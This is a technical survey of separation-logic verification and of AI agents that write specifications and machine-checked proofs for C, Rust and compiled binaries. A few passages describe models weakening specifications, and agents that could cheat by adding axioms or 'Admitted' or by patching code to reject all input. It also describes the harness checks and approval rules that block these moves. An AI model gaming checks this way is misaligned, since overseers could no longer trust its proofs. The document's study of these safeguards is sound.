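
Threads that share memory through a lock cause few new problems for entailment. The programmer attaches a formula to the lock, and a thread that acquires the lock gains the memory the formula describes. The checker must prove that the formula holds again before the thread releases the lock. This entailment is about as hard as it would be for the same data structure in a single-threaded program.

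Data structures without locks are harder. Suppose two threads both run

```
c = pop(s);
free(c);
```

on a shared stack. If `pop` can give both threads the same cell, the program commits a double free. The specification of `pop` therefore has to guarantee that each call behaves as if it happened at a single instant. Specialists call this linearizability.

In a keynote at ASL (2022), a workshop on separation logics, Ralf Jung explained that people regularly use concurrent separation logic to prove linearizability, but that a proof inside the logic cannot then use that result. For example, one can prove the stack correct but not use that proof to verify the two threads. Iris, a framework for the proof assistant Rocq, solves this with a special kind of Hoare triple for operations that behave atomically. Iris formulas can quantify over other formulas, which makes Iris far more expressive than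 symbolic heaps but rules out a general decision procedure.

The table lists the main obstacle for each feature. "Undecidability" refers to the general problem, and many individual entailments in those rows are easy.

| Program feature | Main obstacle to automation |
|---|---|
| Joining list segments, as in `append_tail` | Procedure exists, but VeriFast does not implement it |
| Sorted lists and search trees | Procedure exists, but Smallfoot and VeriFast do not implement it |
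| Balanced trees | Undecidability |
| Arrays whose indices use only addition | Running time |
| Arrays whose indices multiply variables | Undecidability |
| Shared nodes and general graphs | Undecidability |
| Trees with parent pointers | Running time |
| Threads with locks | Same as for the data structure the lock protects |
| Threads without locks | Undecidability |

### How well do specialised solvers do?

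SL-COMP is a competition for solvers that check separation logic formulas. The formulas are ready-made, so the solvers don't have to execute a program or find invariants. The latest edition with a detailed published report is the third, from April 2019, in which eleven solvers competed on about 1,300 problems (Sighireanu, 2021, *SL-COMP*). *Call for SL-COMP 2022* (Le, 2022) announced a fourth edition for July 2022.

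Roughly three quarters of the problems were entailments, in six divisions:

| Kind of entailment | Problems | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| List segments only | 296 | Asterix |
| Nested lists, skip lists and similar | 60 | S2S |
| General user-defined predicates | 312 | S2S |
| The same, with arithmetic | 75 | S2S |
| The same, with "there exists" | 73 | S2S |
| The same, with both | 181 | S2S |

S2S, a solver based on cyclic proof, answered every problem correctly in the five divisions it won. Four of those divisions allow predicates for which entailment is undecidable. Any sound solver must therefore miss some entailments, but the benchmark needn't contain them.

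Sighireanu is somewhat cautious about the result. The problems were public in advance, so teams could tune their solvers to them, and the teams had written many of the problems themselves. Songbird's developers had contributed over 95% of the problems in the division with both arithmetic and "there exists". The expected answers for 5% of the problems also had to be changed. Most of the other solvers still had trouble with the undecidable divisions.

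A later experiment shows more clearly what solvers leave unsolved. Le and Le ran six solvers on problems from the 2022 benchmark, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The table gives the number of correct answers for true and false entailments in two divisions.

| Solver | Lists, true (174) | Lists, false (122) | Nested and skip lists, true (36) | Nested and skip lists, false (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
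| S2S-Lin | 174 | 122 | 36 | 24 |
| Spen | 174 | 122 | 13 | 14 |
| Songbird | 174 | 12 | 35 | 2 |
| SLS | 174 | 12 | 35 | 2 |
| Harrsh | 116 | 39 | 27 | 18 |
| Cyclist | 58 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Songbird, SLS and Cyclist did badly on the false entailments because they are designed to find proofs. Harrsh has a decision procedure that covers these problems, but it often ran out of time. With forty minutes per problem, Harrsh and Songbird answered every problem in the list division correctly. S2S-Lin took six seconds for the entire division, or about a fiftieth of a second per problem.

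Le and Le developed S2S-Lin themselves and chose problems within its scope. They say that Harrsh and Spen struggled with problems within their own scope, so good engineering matters as much as theory. Joining two list segments is routine for several of these solvers. The 2019 competition didn't test arrays or concurrent programs. Sighireanu suggested adding arrays later.

### The Rust standard library

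A large verification project has to decide which functions are worth a hand-written proof. The compiler for the Rust programming language prevents most memory errors, except in code the programmer marks as `unsafe`. Rust's standard library has roughly 34,000 functions, some of which rely on unsafe code, and a new version appears every six weeks.

The Rust Foundation and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched a contest to verify the Rust standard library in November 2024. They divide the work into challenges with cash rewards, and contributors may use any of several approved tools. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* gives the results as of 1 September 2026. Most come from Kani, a bounded model checker. Contributors have also written more than 50 proofs in VeriFast, which supports Rust as well as C.

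Kani starts from a harness, a small program that calls one function with arbitrary inputs. It expands each loop a limited number of times and translates the call into a formula that is satisfiable if some input causes an error. A solver then searches for such an input. For a function that takes two 64-bit integers and has no loops, one formula covers all 2¹²⁸ inputs, and nobody has to write an invariant or a lemma.

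The method needs so little guidance that a program can also generate the harnesses. Contributors had written 725 harnesses by hand when the AWS team behind Kani built Autoharness, which generated 16,748. Kani verified 11,970 of these, checking for out-of-bounds accesses, null and dangling dereferences, uninitialised memory, and arithmetic overflow in unsafe code.

The Rust Foundation cautions that these results aren't all equally important. Of the generated harnesses, 4,645 are for unsafe functions and 1,126 are for safe functions that contain unsafe code. Almost 11,000 are for other functions, where the compiler already rules out most memory errors.

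Bounded model checking works less well for linked structures. Many functions accept any integer, but an arbitrary pointer rarely points to the start of a well-formed list, so the harness has to build the list itself, up to some fixed length. A bounded model checker could test `append_tail` on every list of up to ten nodes without annotations, but it would miss an error that occurs only on longer lists. VeriFast's proof covers lists of every length but needs 34 lines of annotation. This is why the contest uses bounded model checking for straightforward code and VeriFast for pointer-heavy data structures.

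Growth in hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025, when these preconditions and postconditions for individual functions covered only a small part of the library. Autoharness extended coverage to more functions with simple inputs. A person or program must still supply the invariants, folds and lemmas for a VeriFast proof of a linked structure.

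## Can language models supply the missing annotations and proofs?

Language models can write many of the invariants, lemmas and proofs that automatic tools fail to find, but their success rates vary widely. Older models, given one attempt to annotate C functions for VeriFast, succeeded 31% of the time. A newer model, given up to thirty attempts per lemma, proved all of the several thousand lemmas that experts had already stated. All of these models make mistakes, but a sound checker can reject the incorrect output.

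### Proposing and checking

A model proposes an invariant, a lemma or a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects it, so a wrong proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem.

A language model can usefully propose proofs because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof assistant checks a finished proof by comparing each step with a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof by trying every possible text is hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. A language model skips nearly all of these texts because it has learned what proofs tend to look like. It will still miss some true entailments, as every sound prover does.

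Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications*, give an example of a plausible proposal that fails. A function from an old aerospace program adds up the first `len` elements of an array. Simplified, its loop is

```
i = 0;
sum = 0;
for (; i < p->len; i++) {
    sum = sum + p->pkv[i];
}
```

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both proposed an invariant that includes 0 ≤ i ≤ `p->len`. The length may be negative, in which case the invariant fails the check on entry. If `len` is −1, for example, the program reaches the loop with i = 0, and 0 ≤ −1 is false. A human reviewer could easily miss this, since the invariant holds whenever the loop body runs at least once. GPT-4o repeated the mistake even when told to consider the case where the loop never runs.

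SESpec leaves less for the model to guess. It uses symbolic execution to compute exact descriptions of loop-free code. At each loop, it works out which variables change and writes a template for the invariant, with conditions such as "if 0 < `len`". The model only fills in the blanks. Frama-C, a verifier for C that doesn't use separation logic, then checks the result, and its error messages guide the next attempt. SESpec did better than AutoSpec and ACInv, two earlier tools that use language models, on several kinds of program, including ones with singly linked lists.

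The argument for proposing and checking has two limits. The first is that the checker must be sound. VeriFast consists of about 30,000 lines of OCaml that nobody has formally verified, so a bug in it could let an unsafe program pass. *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) describes an early extension that writes a Rocq proof after VeriFast verifies a Rust program, so that Rocq can check the result independently. *QCP* also relies on Rocq. It generates a list of everything that needs a proof, and Rocq rejects the result if any of those proofs is missing or wrong.

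The other limit is that a verifier cannot check whether a specification matches what the programmer wants. An invariant only has to make the proof work, so the verifier can check it completely. If a model weakens a postcondition in the specification, however, the verifier may correctly prove the weaker claim.

### Annotations for VeriFast

Fan and colleagues, who published the annotated version of `append_tail`, tested how well language models write annotations for VeriFast. They used 303 C functions from 60 programs, all of which VeriFast can verify with the right annotations. Fifty of the programs came from VeriFast's public repository, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. The researchers wrote the other ten themselves to rule this out for those programs.

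The researchers removed the annotations and described the intended behaviour of each function in one of three ways: in English comments, in formal preconditions and postconditions, or in formal conditions with extra details that VeriFast needs, such as limits on integers. The model had to write everything else.

The study began with trials on the 45 functions in the new programs. The researchers tried eight prompting methods with GPT-4o. The best method handled one function at a time and added passages from the VeriFast tutorial and example programs that shared words with the task. With this prompt and the most detailed descriptions, 64% of GPT-4o's outputs passed. The researchers then compared ten models and kept the best three.

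In the full study, each of the three models made one attempt at each function with each kind of description, producing 2,727 outputs. VeriFast accepted 855 of them, or 31.4%. The table shows the success rates.

| Description given to the model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English comments | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
| Formal conditions | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
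| Formal conditions with extra details | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% | 39.9% |

The models did worst on the kinds of code that are hardest to verify automatically. They succeeded on 51% of functions that use the heap in simple ways, but on 31% of functions with recursive predicates, 12% of concurrent functions and 11% of functions with loops.

To find out why the models failed, Fan and colleagues repaired by hand all 354 failed outputs for 50 functions that the models often got wrong. They counted 1,652 errors. About 23% were syntax or type errors. Another 71% were annotations that made logical sense but left out something VeriFast needed, such as a command to open a predicate. Only 6% were logically wrong or too weak. They therefore attribute 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of separation-logic verifiers.

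That figure slightly understates the difficulty of the remaining problem. In one of the study's examples, a loop walks along a list and the model leaves out the lemma that joins two segments. Fan and colleagues count this among the 71% because nothing the model wrote was false. But to supply the lemma, a model has to notice that the proof needs induction and state the right fact, which takes more than knowing VeriFast's commands. Many other errors were trivial, though. Nearly half concerned simple commands such as opening and closing predicates, and an automatic option in VeriFast would have fixed 39% of the errors in those two commands.

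The models also altered the behaviour of the source code in 9% of outputs, more than half the time by introducing compilation errors. In about 7%, they weakened or otherwise changed the preconditions and postconditions. Fan and colleagues point out that some programs can't be verified without a stronger specification or a change to the code, so forbidding all such edits would make those programs impossible to verify.

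The 31.4% figure is a poor estimate of what models can do now, because the study tested three models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them neither VeriFast's error messages nor a second attempt. An earlier study by Rego and colleagues, which inspired this one, tested only GPT-4o and is now mainly of historical interest.

### Proving what the solver leaves over

Even when the specifications and invariants are correct, a verifier's solver can fail to prove some entailments. *SL-VC*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, contains 208 proof obligations from real C programs. They come from data structures and algorithms, the linked-list library of the LiteOS kernel, and mini-gmp, a small library for arithmetic on very large integers. Standard solvers often fail on such obligations, and general-purpose language models and existing model-based provers for Rocq also struggled with them.

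The benchmark comes with a specialised method called SPLIT. It gives the model a library of tactics, which are commands that carry out proof steps, designed so that the model can predict what each will do. It also separates reasoning about the heap from reasoning about data. Consider the entailment

v = w + 1 ∧ x ↦ v ⊨ x ↦ (w + 1).

Matching the two cells leaves only the arithmetic equation v = w + 1 to prove, which is already an assumption. SPLIT consistently outperformed the other approaches on the benchmark.

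Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about method. They argue that a strong model needs only a strict checker and the chance to try again, not a special proof strategy. Their system, Aria, runs Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, the Rocq framework for concurrent separation logic, and had the agent write new ones.

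For each lemma, the agent reads the source file and writes a proof. If Rocq rejects it, the agent receives the line that failed, the error message and the remaining goal. The agent can make up to thirty attempts. To prevent some kinds of cheating, the program around the agent rejects new axioms, changes to the lemmas, and `Admitted`, a Rocq command that accepts a lemma without proof. It also stops any proof step that runs for more than 300 seconds.

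Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. The hardest needed 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, and no human expert intervened. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a set that verifies parts of Rust's standard library, including types that threads use to share memory.

The Iris proofs are public, so the model may have memorised them. Aria had no access to the internet or to older versions of the files, and Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differ from the published ones except in trivial one-line cases. They also tested it on 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. Aria proved them all, 90% on the first attempt. This is good evidence against simple copying, although the model could still have learned from Rocq proofs of the same mathematics.

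A more important limitation is that experts had already divided the theory into lemmas and stated each one correctly. To prove `append_tail`, someone must first notice that the proof needs a lemma about joining segments, and Aria's test doesn't measure that ability. How the experts divide the theory also matters. The Lean version has 72 small lemmas that cover roughly the same material as 49 larger ones in the Rocq version, and Aria's first-attempt success rate on the Rocq version was only 76%.

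Kan and colleagues didn't run Aria on the SL-VC obligations, so the two results don't show whether a newer model would still benefit from SPLIT. They suggest, though, that a model's failure on one attempt is weak evidence of what it can achieve with precise feedback. The choice of model also matters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.7 on 40 lemmas with short proofs but took about seven times as long. It often failed on lemmas whose proofs were longer than about fifty lines, even after thirty attempts.

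Other projects from this period report large gains. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a researcher used Opus 4.6 to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. In *VeruSAGE*, a study of Rust systems code, the best agent completed over 80% of the verification tasks in a benchmark and over 90% of a separate set that human experts had not yet finished. VeruSAGE uses Verus, which is not a separation-logic verifier, so its results may not carry over to proofs about linked structures in C.

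### When a proof gets stuck

An agent that can't finish a proof has to work out why. *KernelArmor* (November 2026), a paper on a verifier for GPU programs written in CUDA, distinguishes three explanations: the code contains a bug, the verifier failed to complete a valid proof, or the code uses a feature that the verifier cannot model. An agent that mistakes an incomplete proof for a bug may rewrite correct code and make it slower. Of about 1,400 GPU programs, the verifier proved 11.4% memory-safe and thread-safe and reported potential bugs in 78.6%.

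A proof may also fail because of the annotation. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a proof about a decompression library. The decoder moves through a series of phases and relies on a smaller decoder that it must set up first. An agent had to prove that the next phase could not be "copy" while the smaller decoder was only partly set up. This was true of every state the program could reach, but the loop invariant didn't include it, which made the goal impossible to prove.

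The agent reported why the goal didn't follow from the invariant, why the C code could never reach the problematic state, and how to strengthen the invariant. The project's rules didn't allow the agent to make this change itself. After a person approved the change, agents proved that the new invariant held at each of the nine places in the code that had to establish it.

The approval wasn't needed for soundness, because a false invariant would have failed at one of those nine places. But the same rule also covers function specifications, where approval does protect the result. An agent could make a difficult proof easy by adding a precondition that callers cannot meet, and no one would discover the mistake until they verified the callers.

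### Writing the specifications

Suresh and colleagues built Spec-Agent to write preconditions and postconditions for large C++ projects. C++ has no well-established verifier for whole programs, so Spec-Agent tests its specifications instead of proving them. It analyses each function and runs its existing tests to see whether the function contains loops or uses the heap. It uses the results to choose one of four logics, ranging from simple true-or-false conditions to separation logic with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

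A language model then writes a specification, which Spec-Agent compiles into checks that run with the program. For x ↦ n, the check reads the cell at x and compares its value with n. For A * B, it records the addresses that each side uses and checks that they don't overlap. A fuzzer runs the function on many generated inputs. If an input violates the specification, the model receives that input and tries again.

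With the best of four open-weight models, Spec-Agent produced specifications that passed the tests for 86% of 651 functions from BDE, a collection of C++ libraries, and 78% of 508 functions from BlazingMQ, a message-queue system. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached 81% and 67%. On BDE, Spec-Agent cost about $4 with the open-weight model, compared with $41 for Claude Code.

These percentages are limited evidence of memory safety. Most of the specifications don't use separation logic. With one of the models, 65 of the 554 valid specifications for BDE did. Some specifications are also trivial. With the best model, 17% of the valid specifications for BlazingMQ amounted to "true". A specification can also pass the tests and still be wrong for other inputs. The fuzzer rejected 8% of the BlazingMQ specifications that had already passed the project's own tests, and a longer run might reject more.

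CNnotator takes a similar approach to C. A former summer intern at the software research company Galois built it as a step towards translating C into Rust, and describes the work in the company's *Escaping Isla Nublar*. The tool gives a language model the whole project and a tutorial on CN, a specification language for C. The model writes a specification for one function at a time, stating which memory the function needs and which it gives back. CN then constructs memory that satisfies the precondition, runs the function and checks at every stage that it handles the memory correctly. If the test fails, the model tries again.

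The test set had 31 functions that a person could annotate in CN. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 28 at the first attempt and on 30 within three. The older GPT-4o succeeded on 65% at the first attempt. These rates are much higher than those in the VeriFast study, but the task was easier. CN can also prove specifications, but Galois chose testing because a proof would have required loop invariants and other annotations inside the functions. The models in the VeriFast study had trouble with these annotations.

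CNnotator may fail because the function is unsafe, because CN can't express a valid specification, or because the model didn't find one. The tool tries to recognise unsafe functions and explains its reasoning to the user. But a language model judges whether the function is unsafe, and no checker confirms its answer.

A specification can also misstate what the function should do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation and Validation of Memory-Aware Formal Function Specifications*, use machine-checked counterexamples to look for such mistakes. They gave models an English description and the function's name and types for each of 200 programming exercises from the website LeetCode, and had them write separation-logic specifications. Each exercise comes with examples of correct input and output.

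Suppose an exercise is to write a function that inserts a number into a search tree, but the proposed specification requires the function to insert the number plus one. For an empty tree and the number 4, the specification requires a tree containing 5, while the example shows a tree containing 4. Rocq can prove that these trees differ, so the specification must be wrong. Language models asked to judge the specifications sometimes accepted ones that this method refuted. If the method finds no counterexample, the specification may still be wrong for other inputs.

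### Letting the model decide what is safe

A language model can also assess whether a program is safe without formal specifications or proofs. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) describes a system, NLForge, that does this. It starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers. For each function, a language model summarises the memory the function allocates, frees and initialises, and states what callers must guarantee, such as "p must not have been previously freed". When the model reaches a caller, it uses these summaries instead of rereading all the code. It then assesses whether each function is safe, assuming that its callers meet the stated conditions.

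Li and Song tested NLForge on 2,786 tasks from SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers. Each task is to determine whether a program has a certain kind of error, such as an invalid memory access, a leak or an integer overflow. The table shows the total results for two of the four models they tried and for two conventional verifiers.

| Tool | Errors found | Errors missed | Correctly judged safe | False alarms | No answer |
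|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 1,166 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 1,290 | 230 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 1,365 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 1,263 | 0 | 301 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more errors than either conventional tool, but it often raised false alarms, especially for programs with lists and other data structures, where about half of its reports were wrong. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms, but about one in nine of the tasks it judged safe contained an error. Under SV-COMP's scoring rules, which penalise wrong answers heavily, the totals in the table would give CPAchecker 3,904 points, Sonnet −2,198 and GPT-5.4 −5,279.

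The summaries helped the models find errors but often led to more false alarms. In a comparison on most of the same tasks, Sonnet missed 18 errors when it read each program as a whole and 6 when it used summaries, while its false alarms rose from 267 to 307. For Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, missed errors fell from 218 to 97 and false alarms rose from 106 to 277. A mistake in one function's summary can also mislead the model about every function that calls that function.

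When Sonnet judged a task safe, it was right in all but 4 of 1,170 cases. But its answers come with no proof that a separate program could check, so a developer can't tell which four are wrong without analysing the programs again. The error rate could also be much worse on other code, or on code written to deceive the model. Li and Song recommend using current models to support decisions, not to guarantee safety. The models could be most useful where conventional tools give no answer. CPAchecker, for example, gave none on 246 of the 828 data-structure tasks, and a model's warnings could help a developer decide which of those programs to examine first.

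## What low-level code has been proved memory-safe with AI-written proofs?

In the autumn of 2026, several groups published machine-checked proofs about complete compiled programs. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The programs include a small operating-system kernel and tests for 123 open-source libraries. People wrote nearly all of the code; the main exceptions are an interpreter for part of Python and an agent's patches that fixed faulty libraries.

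Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, the largest of these projects and a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem. The project covers 239 tests from 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

### From fuzz test to theorem

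A proof needs a specification, and most C libraries don't have one. OSS-Verify instead reuses the test harnesses that projects supply to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. A harness is a short function that receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library. The fuzzer looks for inputs that make the harness crash, while OSS-Verify requires a proof that no such input exists. Kani's harnesses serve the same purpose in the Rust contest.

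In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler turns the library and the harness into one executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. The executable contains its own copy of every library function it needs, so its machine code determines everything the program can do. A generator then combines the executable with formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and produces the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand for a particular library. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the proof.

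Proofs about machine code are long, but they need fewer assumptions than proofs about C. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a compiler bug can't invalidate them, because they concern the compiler's output. One processor model also works for every programming language, and its rules are probably simpler than C's. The trusted base still includes Rocq, the harness, and the models of the processor and Linux.

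### What "never crashes" covers

A processor keeps no record of where a `malloc` block ends. If a program writes past the end of one block and into another, it usually keeps running with corrupted data. A proof that the plain program never crashes would therefore miss many memory errors.

OSS-Verify deals with this by compiling C and C++ code with AddressSanitizer, a standard debugging tool that turns memory errors into crashes. AddressSanitizer puts guard zones around blocks and keeps freed blocks out of use for a while. Before each memory access, it adds a check that stops the program with an error if the address lies in a guard zone or a freed block. A second tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, adds similar checks for errors such as an invalid shift.

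The theorem states that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program terminates normally, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion. It covers every result the modelled operating system can return and every memory layout in the model. The model covers a single thread.

This is stronger in one respect than separation logic's Hoare triples, which allow a program to run forever. Some harnesses also compress the input, decompress it and check that the result matches the original, so their proofs establish more than memory safety.

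In another respect the theorem is weaker than a valid triple, because AddressSanitizer is a bug detector and can miss an access that jumps over a guard zone into another live block. A valid triple excludes such an access. People also normally run libraries without the sanitizers. Lim and colleagues mention that a proof also shows the program to be "trace-equivalent across builds", presumably so that the result carries over to the ordinary build.

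### Why the proofs are so long

cJSON, one of the libraries, reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. It has about 4,000 lines of C. The parser turns text into linked records on the heap, and following a link looks like this in C:

```
item = item->next;
```

In separation logic, one rule covers this read. On RISC-V, the read itself can be a single instruction:

```
ld a0, 0(a0)
```

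This instruction reads the eight bytes at the address in register a0 and writes them to a0. A proof about the machine has to establish that the processor has reached this instruction, that the bytes in memory at that point encode it, and that the program hasn't overwritten its own code. It must also show that the eight bytes are readable and that every other register and every byte of memory stays the same. AddressSanitizer adds several more instructions before the load, and each needs the same kind of proof, as do the instructions of the memory allocator and of the code that runs before the harness starts.

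Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives that figure for a binary with 18,000 instructions, which works out at about 33 lines per instruction. The VeriFast programs in Fan and colleagues' study needed only about two lines of annotation per line of C, partly because VeriFast works out the small steps itself, whereas Rocq's kernel requires a justification for every one. There is also little reason to keep a proof short when nobody has to read it.

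Longer proofs cost more to generate. Lim and colleagues list this token cost among the obstacles to routine verification, along with the lack of reuse between proofs. For example, if two binaries contain the same C library, an agent would ideally prove facts about it only once. But manual verification can take years of work. People spent roughly twenty person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, after about two person-years building it.

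### Bugs and patches

The agent found hundreds of bugs in libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, as well as logic errors.

When the agent finds a real bug, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. The agent then patches the library, the generator produces a new theorem for the patched binary, and the agent proves it. The final theorem therefore does not cover the version that people had installed before the patch.

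Patching also gives the agent a way to cheat. It could make a parser reject every input, then easily prove that the parser never crashes. Rocq would accept the proof because the theorem is true. OSS-Verify therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and keeps a log for auditing. The patches that remain are AI-written low-level code with a proof of memory safety, although each is a small change to a human-written program.

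### One test is not the whole library

A harness usually calls a few of the library's functions in a fixed order. Lim and colleagues show how much this can leave out with a small library that reads a stream in pieces. Simplified, its read function does the following:

```
if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;
if (n > s->size) n = s->size;
memcpy(out, s->data + s->pos, n);
s->pos += n;
```

Here `n` is the number of bytes the caller wants and `pos` is the current position in the stream. The second line is wrong because it limits `n` to the size of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes left, `s->size - s->pos`.

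The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read `pos` is 0, so the two limits are the same and the harness is safe for every input. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at position 40 and its last 16 bytes lie beyond the end. The proof about the harness is correct, yet any ordinary user of the library could still trigger an out-of-bounds read.

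The example is invented, but the fixed order of calls is common in real harnesses. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 OSS-Verify libraries with public proofs and counted how many of each library's functions appear in its harness. They also had agents write new "verification harnesses", which use the input bytes to choose an arbitrary sequence of calls and skip any call that the library's documentation forbids. The table gives the share of functions covered for some of the better-known libraries.

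| Library | Existing fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The cJSON theorem therefore covers only a small part of what the library offers. For example, a program that builds a JSON document piece by piece would rely on functions the theorem doesn't cover. The percentages are a rough guide, because some libraries have more than one entry point in OSS-Verify. They also measure only which functions a harness calls, and a harness could call every function but always in the same order.

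Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses safe. They are harder to verify because data survives from one call to the next, so the proof needs an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls. In the example, the invariant is `pos` ≤ `size`, which the faulty line fails to preserve. For real libraries, the invariant has to describe linked structures on the heap and which code may use each buffer, which is what separation logic was designed for. The harnesses are useful even without proofs, because Lim and colleagues found new bugs by running them as ordinary fuzz tests.

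### A kernel proved in separation logic

Neither Lim and colleagues nor OpenNET reports that the OSS-Verify proofs use separation logic. The theorem doesn't show whether they do, because it is about runs of a machine and would be the same whichever logic Claude used to prove it. Dino Distefano, who helped to develop bi-abduction, is an author of the study, but that is little evidence that the proofs use separation logic.

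In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify the binary of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. They built on Iris, the Rocq framework for concurrent separation logic. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions.

In their version of the logic, the pieces that * separates include a core's registers and parts of the devices as well as memory cells, so the frame rule lets a function's proof leave out registers and devices that the function doesn't use. A final theorem about the logic then converts these proofs into a statement about the machine alone, that every execution preserves the kernel's invariants from the moment the power comes on.

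It follows that the kernel never frees memory twice or makes a stray memory access, and that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, their main theorem also in effect rules out buffer overflows and use after free. Unlike OSS-Verify, the proof covers eight cores running at once, interrupts, and devices that write to memory on their own. It also covers power failures. It doesn't guarantee that the kernel ever produces any output, only that whatever it does is allowed.

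The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 180 lines per instruction. That is over five times the OSS-Verify figure, but the count includes the framework, and the proof establishes much more. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, as well as a bug in the official RISC-V model.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did much of this work themselves. They designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. Their result shows that separation logic scales to a complete concurrent kernel at the level of machine instructions when an agent does the tedious part.

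### An interpreter that Claude wrote

Anthropic's study also includes an interpreter for a subset of Python, which Claude wrote from scratch in Rust. OpenNET reports that a proof in Verus, a verifier for Rust, shows that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python implementation.

CPython is a large C program, and Python has no complete official mathematical definition. A proof like this therefore needs a formal description of what each Python program should do, and that description could be wrong. To look for discrepancies, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

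The proof applies to every program in the subset, but it depends on the formal description being accurate. The tests use the real CPython, but random programs may rarely contain the unusual combinations of features needed to expose a mistake.

This is better evidence about AI-written code than the library proofs, since an agent wrote both the program and its proof. It is less impressive as evidence about memory safety, because the Rust compiler already prevents most memory errors outside `unsafe` code, so the hard part of the proof is showing that the interpreter gives the right answers. A comparable result for AI-written C, with its own linked structures and manual freeing, would be more direct evidence about memory safety.

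Some developers have agents write assembly directly, without a compiler's help. zkSecurity describes a project in which Claude Code writes RISC-V assembly and proves it correct in Lean. The programs are meant for zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Debugging is very hard there because the public evidence reveals almost nothing about what went wrong. A similar project on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, carries a warning not to use it for anything of value. An AI system generated its rules for how each instruction behaves, and nobody has checked them against the official RISC-V specification. Proofs about that code may therefore not hold on real RISC-V processors.

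### Signal and x86

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a larger proof about libsignal, the reference implementation of the messaging app Signal's protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which runs to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and concerns the library as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs without help, and Lean's kernel checked the results against the approved specifications. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

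The main theorems state cryptographic guarantees, for example that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that the two parties to a conversation are who they claim to be. The theorems rule out any memory error in the verified code that would break these guarantees, but not an out-of-bounds read whose result the program ignores, so general memory safety doesn't follow from them alone. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) also notes that the proof covers a test binary for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal.

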